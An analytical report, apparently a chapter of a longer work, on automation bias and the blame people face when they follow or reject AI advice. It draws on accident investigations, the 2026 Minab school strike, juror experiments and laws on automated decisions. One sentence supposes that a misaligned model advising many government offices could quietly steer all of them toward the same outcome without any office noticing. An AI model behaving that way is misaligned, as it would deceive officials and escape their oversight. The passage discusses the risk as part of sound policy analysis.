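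Freedom-of-information requests fill only some of the gap. The British government initially refused to release Kyle's queries, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. His former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also refused a broader request for all ministers' chatbot records (*Response*, 2025). Scottish officials found no attempts by ministers to reach ChatGPT from government-managed devices, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, but they keep access logs for only six months, and the logs wouldn't include a minister's own phone.

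A government that wanted better evidence of how models influence officials could require them to write down a provisional view before consulting a model on certain important decisions, and to save the full conversation. It would then have a record of both the official's unaided judgment and the model's advice. This would take a few minutes per decision. However, officials who expected journalists to read these records might ask their real questions from a private account.

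### Many leaders asking the same few models

Two ministers who ask ChatGPT the same question may get much the same answer, whereas their own advisers would usually differ in training and experience. Governments are buying access on a scale that makes this more likely. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce for one year at a nominal price of $1, and by July 2026 the American military's AI service, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users, as Nextgov/FCW reported. Jaitley and colleagues found that 29% of the federal judges they surveyed had used ChatGPT at work and fewer than 1% had used Claude.

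Governments that share an adviser are more likely to be wrong at the same time. Suppose 20 governments each follow an adviser's answer to the same question, and any adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong. On average, two governments will get it wrong, whether or not they share an adviser. If they use 20 separate advisers whose errors are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that more than five get it wrong. If they all use one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 20 get it wrong.

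The real situation is somewhere between those extremes. Human advisers often read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes. Chatbot users phrase their questions differently, and the same model can give different answers to similar questions. Some leaders also use more than one model, as Kristersson does, though two models can share a bias.

Shared advice also makes comparing decisions, a common way of catching mistakes, less reliable. Kristersson asks chatbots what other countries have done, which is useful if those countries decided independently. If their leaders had asked the same chatbot first, several governments' choices could reflect one model's advice, and Sweden might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

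A misaligned model that advises thousands of offices could slightly favour the same outcome across them, and no single office would see enough cases to notice. But a shared model is easier to test than thousands of human advisers, and its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once. However, tests of the model can't show how many officials followed its advice.

The figures on access don't show that governments' decisions have become more alike. To test whether they have, researchers could compare similar agencies that gained access to a model at different times and see whether their decisions converged. They would also have to rule out ordinary copying, since governments have long borrowed one another's policies.

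## Accidents, blame and the moral crumple zone

Officials who take a chatbot's advice often leave no record of it, but after a plane crash or reactor accident, investigators spend months working out what each person could see and do, minute by minute. Their reports describe in unusual detail how people behave when automation fails, and the public reaction shows who is blamed.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for an accident often falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. The paper is mainly about how the public and the press assign blame, especially in the United States, and less about legal liability.

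### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

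The operators faced a mass of alarms and had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems and called for better control rooms, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

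Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the public story left out other people's part in the accident. The plant's managers knew that the pipe had been clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to save time and money by cutting corners when testing valves.

### Air France 447

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet flying from Brazil to France. The autopilot couldn't work without a speed reading, so it handed control to the pilots, and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The other tried to correct this, but the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

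The stall warning made matters worse. When the nose was at an extreme angle, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators described a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the pilots' training. American headlines focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

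The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly. Because of automation, they had much less practice at flying by hand, yet they had to do it in an emergency. Under American rules, the pilot is "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot is certified as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that under such rules, only the pilot can be at fault when the handover goes wrong.

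### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Yet the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief had already said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could be charged.

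Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

But Vasquez had some control. The safety board concluded in its final report that she had been looking at her phone, and that if she had been watching the road she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. The criminal case punished only Vasquez's part in the failure.

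### What carries over to advice

In all three accidents the automation acted by itself, and people had to intervene or take over. An advisory system does nothing until someone accepts its recommendation, so that person usually has more time and a clearer right to refuse than a pilot in a falling plane. The operators at Three Mile Island also caused damage by switching off automatic safety equipment, which is close to the opposite of deferring to it.

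An official, like an operator, can correct only the errors they can see, and other people decide what appears on the screen. Long reliance on software can also weaken the skills people need when it fails. When software only advises, it is particularly easy to blame the person who follows the advice, because their name is on the decision.

These cases don't show how common moral crumple zones are, because investigations begin with failures, as do the press reports on women killed after VioGén rated their risk as low. Many other pilots may have coped with frozen sensors without becoming the subject of a long report. Elish chose the cases to illustrate the concept, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

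Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display showed that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. According to Elish, this may be because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when little else is known.

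### The strike on a school in Minab

A military strike in 2026 raised the same questions about advice. American forces in the war on Iran used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with people approving the strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined radar, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture and suggested which unit should strike a target and how. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it can also suggest targets and that it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

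On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and said a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. Other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

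The US government has published no findings of its own. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had held the United States responsible. KEYT reported that investigators submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, three weeks after the vote, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

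Accounts of how the mistake happened therefore come from journalists, who rely mostly on unnamed sources. They agree that the intelligence was out of date. Bloomberg's sources said military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems didn't share information.

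The reports disagree more about the software's role. Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended the site and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm hadn't assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a target list the military had built over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

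These accounts are compatible. A false entry could have sat in the records for years, Maven could have passed it on as a recommendation, and staff could have approved it because they trusted Maven, the records or both. If they would have approved the same entry from a printed list, Maven's recommendation didn't change the decision, but Maven may still have mattered by speeding up the work. Bloomberg reported that it cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, which would leave less time for someone to notice a school among the targets.

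A CNN report complicates the claim that staff relied too much on software. Its sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. If the sources are right, officials ignored a computer's warning, much as doctors dismiss drug alerts, and also accepted a recommendation that the warning should have made them doubt.

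Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a chatbot such as Claude apparently was not decisive in selecting the school, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

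The head of Central Command has also said that humans always make the final decision (reported in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*), and the retired general David Petraeus believes a human did so in this case. They are probably right about formal authority. But whoever approved the target may have had very little real authority over it if they had only a moment to decide and a false record to go on.

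Minab doesn't yet fit Elish's pattern, because early suspicion fell on AI and no named operator has taken the blame. That could change when the Pentagon publishes its findings. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes might well have caught the old entry, but they would also give software some authority over which targets people doubt.

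### Experiments on blame

Experiments can vary one detail of a case and see how blame changes, which no accident investigation can do. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had found the problem. These are the shares of jurors who sided with the patient:

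| What the radiologist missed | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario. When the radiologist contradicted a correct AI, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was 14 to 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI brought no statistically significant reduction in that share compared with having no AI. Jurors were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI made errors, according to Penn State.

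*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up with 282 participants, again described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the result. A hospital could therefore make disagreeing with the AI less risky by having staff record their own opinion first, but they would have to read every scan twice.

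Jurors may be right to blame a radiologist more for ignoring a correct warning, since that radiologist had more information than one working alone. But the jurors judged after learning that the warning was correct, while a radiologist has to decide without knowing that and may have seen many false alarms from the same system.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 Americans judge a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to provide standard care reduced their risk of liability, but those who rejected its advice to provide unusual care gained no similar protection.

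Awad and colleagues tested something closer to Elish's claim in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). When a driver and a car shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the car less than the driver. All these experiments used short written cases. Jurors hear days of evidence and argue with one another, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom.

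### When following is safer than deciding

If people face more blame for departing from advice than for following it, deferring to it protects the person who signs off on the decision. Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame and, as in the brain bleed case, has a 73% chance of blame after wrongly rejecting advice and a 50% chance after wrongly accepting it. If *p* is the probability that the official is right in a particular disagreement, rejecting the advice carries a blame risk of 0.73(1 − *p*) and accepting it carries a risk of 0.5*p*. Rejecting is safer only if *p* is above 59%.

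If both mistakes do equal harm, the official should reject the advice whenever *p* is above 50%. Under the borrowed figures, blame would therefore distort only fairly close calls. But if wrongly accepting advice brought blame only 10% of the time, the official would have to be 88% sure the advice was wrong before rejecting it.

The second pattern may be more realistic when an AI raises an alarm. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm usually orders an unnecessary scan, which patients seldom sue over, but a missed bleed can kill someone. So fear of blame should push radiologists to accept the AI's alarms much more than its reassurances. In Kentucky, where the state recommended leniency for most defendants, the same fear may have made judges more lenient.

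People can also have an incentive to check recommendations before following them. Courts fined lawyers who relied on cases that a chatbot had invented, which gives other lawyers a good reason to check. The incentive depends on how an institution treats each kind of mistake, and the institution can change it by reviewing wrongly accepted recommendations as closely as wrongly rejected ones.

### Who really had control

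People could use the idea of a moral crumple zone as an excuse. Anyone who signs a bad decision can say that the system recommended it, and managers can say that no individual was in charge. The lawyers who were fined could easily have checked the output, so it would be wrong to call them victims of the technology.

A fairer way to assign blame is to ask whether the person had the information to recognise the error, enough time to use it, the competence to understand it, and real freedom to refuse. The lawyers had all four. Someone who lacked one of them deserves less blame, and whoever was responsible for the lack deserves more. If staff had 30 seconds per case, for example, we should look at the manager who set the workload.

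| | Information | Time | Competence | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Misleading gauges | Minutes at first, then hours | Poor training for such an event | Could run the pumps, but had limited authority |
| Air France 447 pilots | Enough, but confusing | About four minutes | Little practice at flying by hand | Yes |
| Tempe safety driver | Could see the road, but got no useful warning | A few seconds | Could drive, but had to stay alert for hours | Yes |
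| Minab reviewers | False record, though newer images existed | Reportedly short | Specialists reportedly absent | Unknown |

The operators at Three Mile Island come closest to being a moral crumple zone, because they acted on misleading instrument readings. The Air France pilots could have saved the plane, but their employer and the aircraft's designers share responsibility for how badly prepared the pilots were. Vasquez is the hardest case to judge, because she could have braked and her inattention was partly a choice, but Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly and removed a safety feature that might have made up for her lapse.

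We can't yet apply the test properly to Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. But he was describing such systems in general and couldn't establish how long anybody spent reviewing the school. To judge the people who approved the school as a target, we would need to know what their screens showed, whether the warnings about old intelligence reached them, and what happened to anyone who refused a target that day.

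## How the law decides when advice counts as a decision

Legal rights often depend on whether a person or a machine made a decision. If a machine made it, the person affected may have a right to an explanation or a fresh review, and some laws forbid such decisions unless an exception applies. Courts and regulators have therefore had to say when someone who approves a machine's recommendation counts as having made the decision. They rarely know what that person would have decided without the recommendation, so they look at other facts, and they differ on which ones to use.

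### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis denied prosecutors' claim that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His file included high scores on all three scales of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison. The trial judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

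Loomis argued that using the scores denied him due process, partly because the developer kept its formula secret. The supreme court disagreed but set limits. A judge may consider COMPAS scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report containing the scores must carry written warnings about them.

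The court relied mainly on the trial judge's word in concluding that the scores had not determined this sentence. At a hearing after Loomis had challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may well be true, since Loomis had a long record and his lawyer did not argue that the other factors were too weak to justify the sentence. But people are bad at identifying what influenced them, as the experiments with pilots and analysts showed.

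Requiring independent reasons doesn't solve this problem. Many files contain enough to justify either of two reasonable sentences, so a judge who was swayed by the score could still list other factors. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. Suppose a judge finds the case for probation evenly balanced, and a high score, though only one factor among many, tips the decision towards prison. The ruling forbids this, but nobody else could know it had happened, and even the judge might not. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin pointed out that, all else being equal, a high score will make a lenient sentence much less likely.

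According to the opinion, Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't capture. Auditors could use that figure as a benchmark, although the right rate depends on the tool. Catalan prison staff disagreed with RisCanvi in only 3.2% of cases. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set no expected rate for judges.

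### A credit score that was itself the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having a person sign off at the end.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

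The court disagreed with that last point. It held that "decision" is broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan, which SCHUFA produced automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

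The court also reasoned that if only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know the formula. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which does know it. *Loomis* left responsibility with a judge who, like the bank, couldn't see the formula.

The conclusion that the score was a decision rests on the German court's factual finding about what banks do, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. That finding describes how often banks refuse people with low scores. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 such applicants. The score changed eight decisions if the bank would have refused 90 of them on its own information, and 58 if it would have refused only 40. The CJEU test would probably treat both cases alike. A lender that checks every application carefully and happens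 to agree with the score could therefore fall under the rule. That is a real drawback, though its applicants could at least find out how the score worked.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court extended the ruling's reasoning to a public body's own software, which the public employment service used to sort jobseekers by their employment prospects. Advisers had the final say, but the court held that this did not settle whether the score counted as a decision, and sent the case back for findings on how far the score determined what they did. In February 2025 the EU court ruled in another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result. A company that cites trade secrets must still show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

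An Amsterdam appeal court had already examined a human review in April 2023. Uber had cut off drivers whom its software flagged for fraud, and said its staff reviewed these cases. The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. Under this approach, a court considers what the reviewers did rather than how often they agreed with the software, and the company has to prove that the review was meaningful.

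### Meaningful involvement and automation bias

Britain inherited the GDPR but has since rewritten this part. Under Article 22A of the UK version, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These provisions have applied since February 2026.

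The word "meaningful" rules out a purely formal signature, but the article doesn't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts. British organisations have less reason than those in the EU to pretend that a person decided, because Britain now generally allows automated decisions if these safeguards are in place, with tighter limits where the decisions use sensitive data such as health records.

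Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. The requirement about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people recommendations.

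Laws rarely recognise the problem this directly, but the duty is mostly to make good oversight possible. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

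The Act also exempts a system in one of the listed areas from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. But one that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so an agency that scores individuals can't avoid the label by arguing that its staff decide for themselves.

### Colorado's presumption

California and Colorado draw the line in very different places. California's new rules cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They don't apply to a business whose reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's law covers software that merely guides or assists a decision if it "materially influences" the result, which means the output must be more than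 a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Both sets of rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

Override records can't show whether an output affected the outcome. Colorado deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. If software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a job applicant and the employer reviews it before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision.

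The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as whether they independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it by documenting the manager's review. But if the manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information, the presumption stands.

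The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to an October draft of the rules and urged the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The objection has some merit, because seeing a recommendation often doesn't change the decision, as in most of the disputed bail decisions in Dane County. But a rejected applicant can't know what the manager would have done without the score. The employer can keep records and even test its staff, so it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the employer.

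A bigger weakness is that the rebuttal evidence concerns the quality of the review, but a careful reviewer can still be swayed, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial were. According to Staney, employers can also offer evidence that they made a decision inconsistent with the software's output. This could encourage them to reject a few recommendations for show. Such evidence also doesn't show good judgment, since the judges whose overrides of risk scores were no better than random would have had plenty of it.

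The statute may leave out some influential tools. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly excludes a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. An employer could replace its ranking software with a language model that summarises each application. If the summaries left out some candidates' best work, they could influence the manager's decision as much as scores would.

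Where the law does apply, the employer must give a rejected candidate an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist". That restriction keeps the reviewer from deferring to the same advice, but they could still defer to the first decision. For now, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

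### Homeland Security and the "principal basis" test

American federal agencies mostly apply their test to themselves. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance for people to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

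The Department of Homeland Security has used this wording to leave several immigration enforcement tools out of the category, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Froude works at Democracy Forward, a legal group that often opposes the administration. The memo presumes that such tools are high-impact, but the department says it doesn't fully rely on their outputs when it decides or acts. One is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department's position is that the tower "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

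Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. The claim that people can never review an output without being influenced by it goes too far, since reviewers in several field studies regularly rejected advice. The argument about the towers is stronger, because agents can check an alert before they act on it but can't check the people and vehicles that the tower didn't flag.

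The department could answer that an alert leads only to a closer look, and that any arrest rests on what agents find when they arrive. That is a fair defence of the arrests but a weak one of the decision to send agents. "Not fully relying" on an output is also a much easier standard to meet than the memo's, because a decision can have more than one principal basis. Under the memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency that treats having a reviewer as enough to avoid that label is not applying the memo's test.

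### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, who ran the laboratory study of risk scores with Yiling Chen, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they depend on people to catch software's mistakes, although research suggests that people mostly can't do so reliably. The policies make it easier to adopt flawed tools, because an agency can answer any objection by saying that a human decides. They also shift responsibility from the agencies and developers who chose the tool to the staff who use it, which would make Elish's moral crumple zone partly a product of the law.

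In *Loomis*, the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use, trusting judges to give it the right weight. Justice Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem" in the case. At the hearing, neither side's lawyers could say much about how it worked, and the court had turned down the developer's offer of a brief. A trial judge with a page of warnings will probably understand COMPAS no better than the supreme court did after months of litigation.

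People sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes, as Allegheny County's child-protection workers did with the help of other records and their own experience. This is good evidence against a general claim that oversight fails, but weaker evidence against Green's proposal. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool. Allegheny County might meet these requirements, but an office whose staff lack such records and experience might not.

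Another reply is that human review has value even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A person who loses a benefit can explain their situation to an official and hear the reasons, which matters to many people whatever the result. But an official who never opens the file seems unlikely to provide either, so this reply supports appeals and hearings more than it supports having an official sign recommendations unread.

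It is also hard to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools. Homeland Security might have bought the same towers under any rules. Institutions can fail at Green's task too. Dane County extended its bail software without waiting for the results of its own trial. Still, requiring evidence in advance seems better than assuming that reviewers will cope, and Colorado partly does this by demanding proof that reviewers have time and independent information. Article 14's emphasis on awareness is weaker, given how many false instructions Skitka's students still followed after the best training.

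### An official who approves 200 recommendations a day

Consider an invented official who signs off on software recommendations to continue or stop people's housing benefit. The official handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day, may refuse any recommendation, and refuses about two. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes. Suppose, to compare the tests, that each of them applied to this office:

| Test | Likely result | Fact that matters most |
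|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The official decided | The official can list other reasons for each decision |
| SCHUFA | The software decided | A recommendation to stop payment nearly always succeeds |
| UK | Probably the software | Too little time for meaningful involvement |
| California | Probably the software | The official can't analyse other information |
| Colorado | The software influenced the decision | The official saw the output and can't show a real review |
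| US federal, as written | Probably high-impact | The decision has little else to rest on |
| US federal, as Homeland Security applies it | Possibly not high-impact | A person reviews the output |

The official's right to refuse does little to help the office under most of these tests. The time available for each case matters more. The official has 2.4 minutes per case, and could properly read at most 48 files a day, even by ignoring the other 152. Most of the signatures therefore can't reflect a proper reading, whatever the official's skill or intentions.

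If each file were a single form that took one minute to check, the official would have time to examine all 200. Refusing only two might then mean that the software was good. Colorado's rules would let the office show this, and the UK test probably would too. The SCHUFA test might still treat the recommendations as decisions, because it depends on how closely results follow the score. Planting errors would help the office learn which description was right.

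For the ten-minute files, the office could hire more reviewers or admit that the software decides most cases. If it admitted this, the UK rules would entitle claimants to notice of the automated decision and a new review by a person. Claimants could lose both if the office kept the official's signature and a court accepted it without asking how long each case took.
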